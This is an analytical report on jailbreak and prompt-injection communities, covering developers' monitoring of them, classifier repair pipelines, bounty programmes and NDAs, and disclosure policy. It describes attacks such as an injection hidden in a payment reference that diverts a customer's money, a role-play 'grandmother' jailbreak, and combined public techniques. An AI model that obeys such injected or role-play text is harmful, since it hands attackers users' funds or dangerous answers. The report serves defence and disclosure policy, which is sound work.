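The NCSC's first advice, David C's *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, came on 30 August 2023. It told organisations to design their systems so that the organisation could accept the worst thing the model had permission to do. In its example, a bank's assistant reads a customer's transactions, one of which has an attacker's instruction hidden in the payment reference, and the assistant sends the customer's money to the attacker. The post links to a Reddit thread about Bing's chatbot and to a software company's blog, so government staff were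 reading informal sources by then.

Its successor, published on 8 December 2025, credits a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista for an "attractively simple" rule: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The library's assistant, after reading a borrower's email, would then be able to do only what the borrower could do. The X post's URL dates it to 20 September, 79 days earlier.

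| Idea | Earlier source | Later document | Gap | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models for planning and reading | Willison's blog, 25 April 2023 | CaMeL, March 2025 | About 23 months | The paper credits Willison |
| Avoid combining three risky properties | Willison's blog, 16 June 2025 | Meta's Rule of Two, 31 October 2025 | 137 days | Meta credits Willison |
| Privileges drop to those of the text's author | X, 20 September 2025 | NCSC guidance, 8 December 2025 | 79 days | The guidance links to the post |
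| Protect agents through system design | CaMeL, March 2025 | NCSC guidance, 8 December 2025 | About 9 months | The guidance links to the paper |
| Limit what a fooled model can do | Willison's blog, 25 April 2023 | OWASP draft, 1 July 2023 | 67 days | None in the draft's section on prompt injection |

The last gap probably doesn't measure how fast the blog post spread. Giving a program only the access it needs is a much older security principle, and Wilson's team could have applied it to language models without reading Willison. The table also contains only ideas that later documents adopted, so it omits any good advice that never left a Discord server.

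The central recommendation has changed little since 2023. OWASP (2026) published its latest list on 3 August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model can do and what its outputs can reach. "Excessive agency", giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third on the list.

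Prompt injection stayed first in OWASP's top ten, although it wouldn't have made the list on recorded incidents alone. Security practitioners still rank it as the biggest risk. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to prevent prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but victims may also not notice attacks, or criminals may find other methods easier.

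### Reading advice and following it

This guidance is in demand. OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 list in its first 48 hours, and over 30,000 members on LinkedIn. But downloads don't show whether anyone read the list or acted on it, for example by removing a permission from an agent.

David C was less encouraging in December 2025, more than three years after prompt injection got its name. He said that even experienced web developers often didn't understand it well, and that many security professionals wrongly assumed it worked like SQL injection. Many courses on building AI systems covered it, but not all. This is one expert's impression, not a survey, but he advises organisations on security for a living and is well placed to form it.

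If that is right, slow publication isn't the main obstacle to spreading defensive advice. By the summer of 2023, official documents contained sound basic advice that any developer could read for free. People can try a new attack the same evening, but developers who follow the best defensive advice have to make their product do less. Public code on GitHub could measure adoption better than downloads, because it can show whether an agent that reads strangers' emails also has permission to send email.

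## How do AI developers watch these communities and use what they find?

Anthropic pays outside companies to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It disclosed this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with new classifiers meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. By February 2026 the searches had found no universal jailbreak of those classifiers, although invited testers had found some. Researchers and developers also use public prompts to test safeguards and train classifiers, usually without asking the people who wrote them.

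### What Anthropic says it watches

Anthropic says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that threat-intelligence vendors, which track criminals and their tools online, look for publicly available jailbreaks on its behalf, particularly universal ones. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the vendors also look for leaked API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from its classifiers, so a thief with one of their keys wouldn't need a jailbreak.

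Anthropic wants this information partly to repair its classifiers and partly to check whether its bounties are high enough. If universal jailbreaks sell for more on a black market than Anthropic pays for them, finders have a reason to sell them there, and Anthropic may raise its payments.

The searches also test a forecast. Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By "publicly known" it meant that an internet search for a word like "jailbreak" would readily find them. Whether the forecast holds depends on how quickly the company notices a jailbreak as well as how quickly it blocks it. If a new one appears every *T* days on average, and Anthropic takes *n* days to notice it and *r* days to block it, the share of days on which one is available is about

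(*n* + *r*) / *T*,

provided the periods don't overlap. With three days to notice and seven to block, Anthropic could stay within one day in five only if new jailbreaks appeared at least 50 days apart. If it watched only websites and noticed each jailbreak 23 days late, the average lag in Shen and colleagues' 2023 data, they would have to appear at least 150 days apart.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its vendors "monitor and scrape the deep and dark web". The deep web is everything search engines don't index, such as pages behind a login, and the dark web consists of sites that require special software. Anthropic no longer mentioned public forums, although the vendors were still looking for publicly available jailbreaks. The vendors may have changed where they search, or Anthropic may just have described the same work differently.

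A separate team at the company looks for people who misuse Claude. On its page *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic says this team learns of suspicious activity from its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and "the open source", which presumably means anything public. Forum posts could start an investigation, but Anthropic hasn't said how often they do. It used automated safeguards and the team's investigations to find 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it didn't say what had prompted each investigation.

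Anthropic's public documents don't name the vendors or the forums they watch. They mention attempts to enter private spaces, but not whether vendors use false identities to do so. They also can't show how common such monitoring is at other companies. Employees of most large developers probably read jailbreaking boards and follow people like Pliny on X, but reading posts informally is different from paying someone to search for them. Even a company's public reply to a jailbreak is weak evidence of monitoring. Anthropic answered Pliny's claims about Fable 5 through SecurityWeek, but it could have learned of the posts from a journalist's question.

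### From a post to a repair

Suppose someone writes on Reddit that the film studio's chatbot reveals the ending when the user asks for a grandmother's bedtime story. If the studio worked as Anthropic describes, it would respond roughly like this:

1. A vendor or an employee finds the post and passes it on.
2. Engineers try the prompt on the current chatbot, with its classifiers switched on, and see what other secrets it reveals.
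3. They rate how serious the jailbreak is.
4. A language model writes many variations, for example with a grandfather or a poem.
5. Engineers retrain the classifier on the variations and on harmless requests for stories about grandmothers.
6. They count how many ordinary requests the new classifier wrongly blocks, adjust it if necessary, and put it into the product.

Without the harmless stories in step 5, the classifier might learn to block every grandmother.

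Developers are more likely to respond quickly to a jailbreak that has been posted publicly. Under Anthropic's 2025 plan, the factors that determine the company's response include whether the jailbreak is widely known, the quality of the answers it produces, the work a fix would take and the effect on legitimate users.

In Anthropic's tests, retraining a classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one or two hours, although putting it into the product could take days. The company expected repairs often to take 1 to 10 days in total, but weeks or months if an attack exposed a fundamental weakness. Nine months later it admitted, without giving figures, that repairs had taken longer than it had hoped. Most of the delay probably comes from steps other than retraining, such as confirming what a jailbreak can do and limiting the number of wrongly blocked requests.

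That last problem can take a long time to fix. The classifier that blocked Amazon's technique was ready within 18 days of the government's order, but it flagged more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 had also launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic announced an update 59 days after the launch, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Its staff had rewritten the rules for what to block, asked experts to comment, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. This was a much larger job than blocking one technique, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

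The fix for Amazon's technique began with a report that reached the government, not with a forum post, and Anthropic apparently saw nothing to fix in Pliny's posts. In June, Anthropic also announced a round-the-clock team to watch key channels where people report jailbreaks to the company. The announcement doesn't mention forums.

### Learning from a few examples

The idea of generating variations comes from *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper by Peng and colleagues that Anthropic cites in its plan. They assumed that developers can't prevent every new jailbreak, and studied how well a defence could block each type after developers had seen one example. Their best method, which trained a classifier on automatically generated variations, cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and of unfamiliar types by more than 15. The models they tested are now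 old, but Anthropic built its repair plan on this approach.

Anthropic ran its own test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. It sorted them by date, generated variations of the first half, trained a classifier on those variations and tested it on the second half.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on the later prompts | 11% | 0.53% |
| False-positive rate on certain test sets, such as advanced biology questions | 17.9% | 21.5% |

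Splitting by date makes this a fairer test than a random split, because the classifier never saw the later attacks. But all the prompts came from one red-teaming project, where people were attacking the same kind of system, so new forum posts could differ more from anything the classifier had learned. False positives also rose substantially on questions a biology student might ask, though Anthropic thought more harmless training examples could reduce the increase.

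Google is less optimistic about quick repairs. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes the company's view that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who research jailbreaks, object that some methods can block a whole class of them after a few examples. Each side may be right about a different part of the problem, because a classifier can learn to stop one family of jailbreaks within days while the model behind it can still be vulnerable to the next.

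### Detectors that keep learning

A classifier also needs updating when nobody has reported a problem, because users gradually change their prompts. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of 2023 data, and it missed more jailbreaks as the year went on. They tried to prevent this without paying people to label new prompts every week.

The method first trains the detector on a month of prompts that people have labelled as jailbreaks or harmless. Every week after that, the detector classifies the new prompts, treats its own labels as correct, and retrains on them along with the older data. The table gives the share of jailbreaks each version missed over the whole period.

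| Detector | Missed at a 1% false-positive rate | Missed at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The last column matters most for a large service. A service that receives ten million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 100,000 of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, and still block 10,000 at 0.1%.

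The detector learned as well from its own verdicts as from human labels, but only because it started out accurate. With one week of labelled data instead of a month, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at the 1% false-positive rate. A detector that never updated missed 2.0%, so weekly retraining made the first detector slightly worse, probably because it was training on its own wrong verdicts.

The test was also easier than real use. Most of the jailbreak samples came from the 76 JailbreakChat prompts, each of which appeared about 39 times on average with a different harmful request, so the detector was repeatedly tested on familiar wording. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers wouldn't adapt to the detector, but forum users routinely rewrite prompts that stop working.

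The researchers tested the detector on two automated attacks that weren't in their data. It caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had drawn harmful answers. Their other method, the program that swaps ten different requests into a suspected jailbreak, caught 51% and 79%. But the program was worse than the detector at catching familiar prompts, missing 4.1% of the successful jailbreaks in the main data set at a 1% false-positive rate. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts, who could add them to the detector's training data.

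### Community prompts as data

Piet and colleagues would have preferred to test on a developer's real traffic, but privacy restrictions prevented this. Researchers usually use public prompts instead. *WildTeaming*, a 2024 paper by Jiang and colleagues, was an early large example, although it used logs of people's conversations with chatbots instead of forum posts. The researchers extracted the tricks that users had tried, sorted them into about 5,700 groups, and had a language model combine them into new attacks. They then released 262,000 examples that any developer could use to train a model, including harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

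Researchers also use community techniques to test models, as Zhu and colleagues did with one of Pliny's. SC Media reports that an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 before its launch, and the model didn't comply with any single-message request for help with cyberattacks. This is good evidence that Anthropic had dealt with those techniques in their simplest form, but the test didn't cover longer conversations or new methods, and other partners found a handful of jailbreaks.

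Old public techniques can still work when combined. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A developer that tests each posted technique separately could miss such combinations.

Anthropic says it monitors the attempts people make in its bounty programme and trains on them, so participants can know how the company will use their work. Someone who shared a prompt on JailbreakChat in 2023 made no agreement to such use. Piet and colleagues argue that the benefits of releasing their data outweigh the risks because the techniques were already public. This reasonably answers the worry about helping attackers, but it doesn't address whether the people who wrote the prompts would have agreed. The paper credits the site's creator, Alex Albert, for the collection.

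Many of Inie's interviewees cared about getting credit, so omitting it matters. But credit would often be hard to give, because most posters use pseudonyms and people copy prompts so freely that the first known poster may not be the author. Some authors would also prefer not to appear in a paper, since platforms such as X can now close accounts for jailbreaking. Researchers could at least keep the link to the original post, unless the author has deleted it, and let people ask for their prompts to be removed.

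Posted jailbreaks may also affect later models by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which can include forum threads. A model trained on hundreds of threads about DAN might learn to recognise the trick and refuse, or it might learn how the character is supposed to talk. Piet and colleagues describe developers deliberately adding known jailbreaks to safety training, but they don't measure this accidental effect. Researchers could measure it by training two small models on text that differs only in whether it includes the threads, then comparing how often the same prompts work on each.

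### Contests and jobs

Public contests avoid some of these problems because participants know the organisers will keep their prompts. The organisers also record failed attempts and which model was running, both of which forum posts usually leave out.

HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest in which people tried to override a model's instructions, collected more than 600,000 prompts against three models. In 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a contest on its Arena site in which participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks on 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3%, but this rate doesn't measure a determined attacker's chance of success because people could try again and learn from each attempt.

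Anthropic tested early versions of its classifiers in two rounds. In the first, 405 invited red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak that, on most of the questions, drew answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's. The second was a public challenge in February 2025 with eight questions about chemical weapons. Partway through, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get answers to all eight, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the winners $55,000 in total.

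Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four each took an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. A method that worked on seven questions didn't automatically work on the eighth, which took at least three more hours of active effort.

An automatic grader counted how many important details each answer contained. Anthropic's average scores for successful jailbreaks on the eight questions add up to 38.7 points, about 69% of the 55.95 for a model without safeguards. Anthropic points out that participants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed, so the score probably understates what they could have obtained. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than those from the model without safeguards, 4.8 against 4.4.

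The contest was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the grader told participants how well they were doing. On the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. But the classifiers Anthropic later put into its products were smaller and designed to produce fewer false positives, so the company warned that they might be less robust than those in the contest.

Some people from these communities have gone to work for AI developers, including Albert, who created JailbreakChat and later joined Anthropic. Several of Inie's interviewees had hoped for a similar career, but one well-known hire doesn't show how many got one.

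Anthropic also wants to depend less on outsiders. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Anthropic plans to make its internal red-teamers better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. This is one of several measures it intends to complete before its models reach a threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz thinks the company isn't close to completing all of them.

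### Sharing between companies

When one developer learns of a jailbreak, its competitors often need to know too, because the same method may work on their models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement for its members to share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreement covers members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They ask the companies to use it heavily and to publish how often they do, since outsiders currently can't tell.

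They also want companies to exchange the data they use to fix jailbreaks, as some carmakers share data on self-driving car crashes. If one developer had already generated thousands of variations of a jailbreak, another could train its own classifier on them without starting from a forum post. Companies could, without revealing any method, publish how many jailbreaks they had shared and how long the others took to block them.

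Developers also share some information outside the Forum. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic said it hoped the cases would help other developers recognise similar behaviour on their own platforms. After the dispute over Fable 5, it also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the safeguards it builds in response. A public report can reach companies that don't belong to the Forum, but it can't safely include a working jailbreak, and it usually comes out months after the events.

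### What monitoring misses

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that its vendors had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces, which might reflect either a lack of jailbreaks or a failure to get in. The result is therefore weak evidence that criminals have no universal jailbreaks. The bounty programme is better evidence, since more than 100 people a month were attacking the classifiers and found only a limited number. Both results concern chemical and biological weapons, so they don't show how well monitoring works for the role-play prompts that fill most public boards.

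Public sites have too many posts for developers to check easily. Suppose 2,000 posts a week mention jailbreaks and only four describe a serious one that works. A filter that catches three of the four and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would pass on about 103 posts, and engineers would have to test them all to find the three. False claims take as long to test as true ones, and a famous poster's claim may need a public answer even if it is false.

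More data doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic originally planned to find jailbreaks by running slower, more powerful classifiers over complete past conversations. By February 2026 it had given this less priority because the results weren't actionable enough. Cropped screenshots from Discord show less of the conversation, so they are unlikely to be easier to act on.

Monitoring also collects posts by people who have done nothing wrong. Many people in Grosse and Ebert's survey had tried jailbreaking out of curiosity, and many posts on the cybercrime forum that Hoheisel and colleagues studied weren't about crime. A company can repair a classifier without knowing who wrote a prompt, but investigators looking for criminals need names. Anthropic's threat-intelligence team tries to identify who is behind misuse and bans their accounts. The public versions of its reports don't cover whether vendors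 keep usernames, how long they store posts, or whether someone could lose an account over a post alone.

These choices affect how much a developer can learn. Some Discord users were already trying to keep prompts off public sites in 2023, and if posters came to expect bans, more of them would probably move to places that developers can't enter.

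## Why do finders post in public instead of reporting to the developer?

Posting an ordinary jailbreak in public is often the only way for the finder to get any reward. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all exclude such jailbreaks from their general bounty programmes, so someone who reports one privately may get no money, credit or answer. OpenAI and Anthropic do run bounties for jailbreaks that unlock help with weapons, but entrants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that stops them from talking about what they found. This prevents them from getting credit for their work, which many of Inie's interviewees wanted.

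### Five choices

Suppose someone finds a way to make a leading chatbot answer a wide range of dangerous chemistry questions. They can post the method, report it privately to the developer, submit it to a bounty programme, sell it or keep quiet.

| Choice | Payment | Credit | Legal risk | Chance of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post the method | None directly, perhaps a job later | Immediate | Breaks most developers' terms, and the account may be closed | Good if the developer notices, but attackers can read the post too |
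| Report it privately | Usually none | Only if the developer agrees | Unclear where the developer's legal promises don't mention jailbreaks | Varies greatly between companies |
| Enter a bounty | Up to $50,000 at OpenAI | Usually none in public, because of the NDA | Low for people who follow the rules | Fairly good, since the company has to examine the entry |
| Sell it to criminals | Whatever the buyer will pay | Only among buyers | High | None until the developer finds out |
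| Say nothing | None | None | Low | None unless someone else reports it |

A bounty looks like the best-paid legal choice, but payment is far from certain. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. If an entrant had a one-in-20 chance of being first and spent 50 hours on the attempt, the average for the four people who passed all eight questions in Anthropic's 2025 contest, the expected payment would be $1,250, or $25 an hour. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000, which would raise the expected payment to $50 an hour on the same assumptions.

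An outside bounty programme can also offer credit. Mozilla's 0DIN (2026) named the finder, Monica Muranyi, when it published a jailbreak on 11 August 2026, 357 days after the original disclosure, which it dates to 19 August 2025. Finders of ordinary software flaws commonly wait about 90 days. Nearly a year would be a long wait for someone who wants to show off a jailbreak while it still works.

The legal risk is hard to judge because looking for a jailbreak usually means asking for output that the developer forbids. Companies can reduce the risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who research flaws in good faith. Anthropic makes this promise in the general bounty policy it published on 7 May 2026. However, the company alone decides who has acted in good faith, and it withdraws the protection from anyone who threatens to publish or demands payment as a condition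 of reporting.

Anthropic's disclosure policy puts jailbreaks out of scope and asks people to email them to a separate address. Its safe harbour covers people who research and disclose "vulnerabilities" under the policy, but Anthropic doesn't make clear whether an emailed jailbreak counts as one. A careful finder might want a lawyer's opinion before reporting a jailbreak, which is a lot to ask of a hobbyist.

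### What the developers' rules allow

These terms applied between March and August 2026. The entries for Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and two of Anthropic's programmes rely on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account, published on 3 August.

| Programme | Are jailbreaks in scope? | Is an NDA required? | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public Safety Bug Bounty | No, with case-by-case exceptions | Not mentioned at launch | Not mentioned at launch |
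| OpenAI, private Bio Bounty | Yes, universal jailbreaks that pass its biosafety test | Yes | Not without consent |
| Anthropic, general bounty | No, but it accepts them by email | No | Yes for vulnerabilities, once Anthropic confirms the timing in writing |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Yes, for Fable 5 | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Not without express consent, even after a repair |
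| Google | No | No programme for jailbreaks | No agreed terms |
| Meta | No | No programme for jailbreaks | No agreed terms |
| SpaceXAI | No, but it gives an email address for model problems | None known | No agreed terms |

OpenAI's two programmes cover different harms. When OpenAI (2026) launched the public programme in March, it excluded jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts easily found through a search engine. It may still reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a definite fix. For biological risks, it runs private campaigns.

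The public programme accepts prompt injections that hijack a victim's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. This gives finders a clear rule for an old problem, flaws that a company can't reproduce at will, but the threshold is high. An attack that works one time in three wouldn't qualify, even though an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

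The private programme keeps out many people who post on public forums, because applicants must give OpenAI their name, affiliation and experience, and most forum posters use pseudonyms. From 28 July the programme covered only GPT-5.6. OpenAI promised to tell participating researchers about later changes to its scope, so outsiders may not know whether newer models have been added.

Anthropic's cyber programme, which the company began in the summer of 2026 after the government suspended Fable 5, is much more open. It doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a jailbreak, and finders may also report it to other affected companies. Someone who wants recognition and is willing to wait for a fix has little reason to avoid it.

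Its weapons programme has nearly the opposite terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does, because the suspension gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled cyber reports well. The timing supports them, but the two fields also differ in who benefits from publication. When Anthropic announced the cyber programme, it argued that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to repair. Hardly anyone could use a published answer about nerve agents to protect themselves. Anthropic didn't give this difference as its reason for the stricter weapons terms, so both explanations remain possible.

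### The quarrel over NDAs

Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Both object that the AI bounties' NDAs have no end date, though neither wants finders to publish working weapons-related jailbreaks. In traditional coordinated disclosure, a finder kept quiet for a few months and could still warn other affected companies in private. Under these NDAs, a finder may have to keep quiet indefinitely, even after the company has fixed the flaw.

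These NDAs cause particular trouble when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say neither NDA clearly allows the finder to tell a second developer. Someone who signs one to help a company fix its model may therefore have to leave the others exposed or risk breaking the contract. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked them why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

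Many Hacker News users raised similar objections to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. They said that the NDA would silence entrants, that rejected entrants could not appeal, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report. Some thought the terms allowed OpenAI to refuse payment and still enforce the NDA. One person who said they were very interested in the subject wrote that signing was "a lot to ask". Others called the reward an insult from a company of OpenAI's size and suspected a publicity stunt. They argued that OpenAI could announce that nobody had broken the model even if few skilled people had entered.

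Not everyone in the thread agreed. One commenter pointed out that bounties normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, and Anthropic's general policy includes that rule. Another thought $25,000 would be a huge sum for an amateur. A third suggested that vetting helps OpenAI tell entrants from real attackers, who would type the same kinds of request. OpenAI later addressed the size of the reward and the programme's short duration, but it kept the NDA.

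The thread is good evidence of why some people dislike the bounty, but it can't show how many capable red-teamers stayed away. Complaining is easy, and people who were content to sign the NDA had less reason to comment. OpenAI could answer part of this question by publishing how many people applied, how many it accepted and how many refused to sign.

There are good reasons for secrecy. An attacker could use a published universal jailbreak to collect dangerous answers before the developer blocked it, and the developer couldn't take those answers back. Small changes can also make a patched jailbreak work again, so even an old one may be useful to an attacker. Some bounties also involve unreleased safeguards. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, for example, invited people to attack classifiers that the company hadn't yet deployed publicly.

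These are good reasons to keep prompts and answers secret, but they don't justify hiding how many jailbreaks finders have reported or how long repairs took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs permanently secret, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed period. Finders could also inform governments and other affected companies. Finders would get some credit, and attackers would learn little beyond the fact that a flaw had existed.

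### What happens to a private report

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots of very harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply. When Barton-Cooper tested the jailbreak again in 2026, Grok models resisted it much better. SpaceXAI may have acted on the report, or may have improved its safeguards for other reasons, but it hasn't confirmed either.

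A finder who gets no answer can't tell whether the company is quietly fixing the problem or ignoring the report, and may post a method that engineers are still trying to block. Even a short acknowledgement with an expected date would reduce this risk. Anthropic promises in its general policy to acknowledge reports within three business days, but that promise may not cover jailbreaks reported by email.

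Google sends people who find jailbreaks to the feedback tools in its products, saying that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they receive no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. They can also report unlawful content through another form, which includes a warning that Google may take no action. Both tools concern a particular answer, so neither has a proper place to explain a method that works on hundreds of requests. Even if a full repair takes years, Google would at least learn from a detailed report of a universal jailbreak that a working method exists.

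Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have needed personal contacts at developers to get reports to the right team. A Reddit user with the same finding probably doesn't have those contacts. FAR.AI knows people at many developers, but in Gleave's experience, even developers who listen dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable and don't guarantee a fix.

They suggest that fear of lawsuits could explain why some reports go unanswered, because a record that a company knew about a danger might later help someone prove negligence. They mention that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit developers' liability, a position it later softened. This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report because of it. Understaffed teams and badly sorted inboxes would also leave reports unanswered.

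Barton-Cooper and Gleave are also parties to the dispute, since both find jailbreaks and their organisations could benefit if developers opened up to outside testers. They describe their own experiences openly, but those experiences involve a few companies and unusually serious findings. They also overstate one point when they write that a finder outside a bounty has nowhere safe to send a weapons-related jailbreak. Under its May policy, Anthropic invites people to email it any jailbreak, though it promises very little to those who do.

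### One report for every company

In 2025, Longpre and Appel proposed coordinated flaw reporting for AI, modelled on practices in software security. They called for standard report forms with clear rules for researchers, for developers to accept reports of a wide range of flaws and protect good-faith finders from legal action, and for a shared system to pass reports to everyone affected. The proposed shared system is the basis of FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released on 1 July and describe in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026).

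To design the form, Longpre and colleagues audited 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, some run by developers and others by security bodies and public incident databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and had red-teamers try the form with real flaws they had found earlier. They identified five design problems.

| Problem | Example from the audit | What FLARE-AI does |
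|---|---|---|
| Finders don't know where to report or what will happen next | Many researchers hadn't heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels | Suggests recipients based on the finder's answers |
| Scopes are unclear and categories don't match | Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty | Accepts any flaw or incident |
| Forms ask for too much or too little | One has 7 fields and another has 53, yet most ask only for the model's name and not its version | Requires six fields and shows others when they are relevant |
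| Recipients rarely coordinate | A finder has to file separate reports with each affected company | Produces one report that software at many organisations can read |
| Finders get little guidance on material that is illegal to possess | Only one of the 12 gives guidance on child sexual abuse material | Asks about it first and directs the finder to the authorities |

The fourth problem takes up the most of finders' time. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A post on X takes a few minutes, and engineers at all of the companies might see it. Some people may therefore post publicly just because it is the quickest way to tell everyone.

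Nine of the 12 systems in the audit allow public disclosure, but finders of serious jailbreaks have a much narrower choice. The audit covers flaws of every kind, and several of the nine systems are public databases that exist to publish flaws. The audit also counts Anthropic's general programme, which excludes jailbreaks. The total therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the complaints about NDAs. Only three of the 12 systems offer anonymity.

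FLARE-AI has close ties to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has passed reports of software flaws to affected companies since 1988. Two of the paper's co-authors work at CERT, and the researchers consulted two people from CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the tool sends vulnerability reports directly into CERT/CC's process. At launch, however, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it listed suitable recipients and produced a report that the finder could download and send.

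FLARE-AI can save finders time and allows anonymous reports, but even a finished version couldn't make a company reply, pay a reward or promise not to sue. The audit also lists no public disclosure step for the tool, so finders who want credit still have to arrange publication elsewhere.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to check who the finders are, grade their jailbreaks by a common standard, alert every affected company and relevant government body at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund provided by the developers, and report how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's repairs took. Until such a body exists, they ask developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals.

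This would deal with most of the complaints on Hacker News. But identity checks would put off people who use pseudonyms, including many of the posters whose jailbreaks now appear on Reddit and Discord. A central store of working jailbreaks would also tempt thieves. And if the developers paid for the clearing house, finders might wonder whether it would grade a major funder's flaws harshly. Long-term funding that no single company could withdraw would help with that concern.

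### When does publishing do more good than harm?

Software researchers have long defended publication as a way to force companies to fix flaws. A company can ignore a private email more easily than an article its customers have read. PromptArmor saw this when OpenAI acted on a flaw only after an article about it appeared. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that legal threats and broken promises can also lead researchers to publish, and point to one who recently published six Microsoft flaws.

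Whether the pressure is worth it depends on how much faster the repair comes and how much more misuse the post causes. Suppose people misuse a jailbreak *s* times a day while few know about it, and *p* times a day after someone posts it. The repair takes *R* days after a private report and *Q* days after a public post. If the repair ends all misuse, posting leads to less misuse only when

*p* × *Q* < *s* × *R*, or *p* / *s* < *R* / *Q*.

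If a post shortens the repair time from 60 days to three, posting reduces total misuse only if it makes daily misuse less than 20 times as common. On a board with tens of thousands of readers, the increase could easily be larger than that. If the company ignores private reports, a repair takes much longer without a post, and the case for posting gets stronger. A developer can therefore make posting less attractive by responding to private reports.

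Real repairs seldom end all misuse, which weakens the case for posting. Readers can alter a blocked prompt until it works again or try it on another company's model. A post also can't speed up the repair of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Nobody has good estimates of *s* and *p*. An error in those estimates matters little when the worst result is a rude answer, but it could matter a great deal when the answers concern chemical weapons.

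Publishing a software flaw also helps customers directly, since they can install a patch or switch off the faulty feature. A chatbot's users usually can't do anything similar about a jailbreak, and the people an attacker might harm may never have used the chatbot. Prompt injection is more like a software flaw, because a company that reads about a new injection can respond that afternoon by removing its assistant's permission to send email.

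An AI developer can update a chatbot on its own servers for everyone at once, while a software maker's customers may take months to install a patch. Finders could therefore publish soon after the repair if other companies' models didn't have the same weakness. If each of five companies independently has a 90% chance of repairing a jailbreak within 90 days, the chance that all five finish in time is only 59%.

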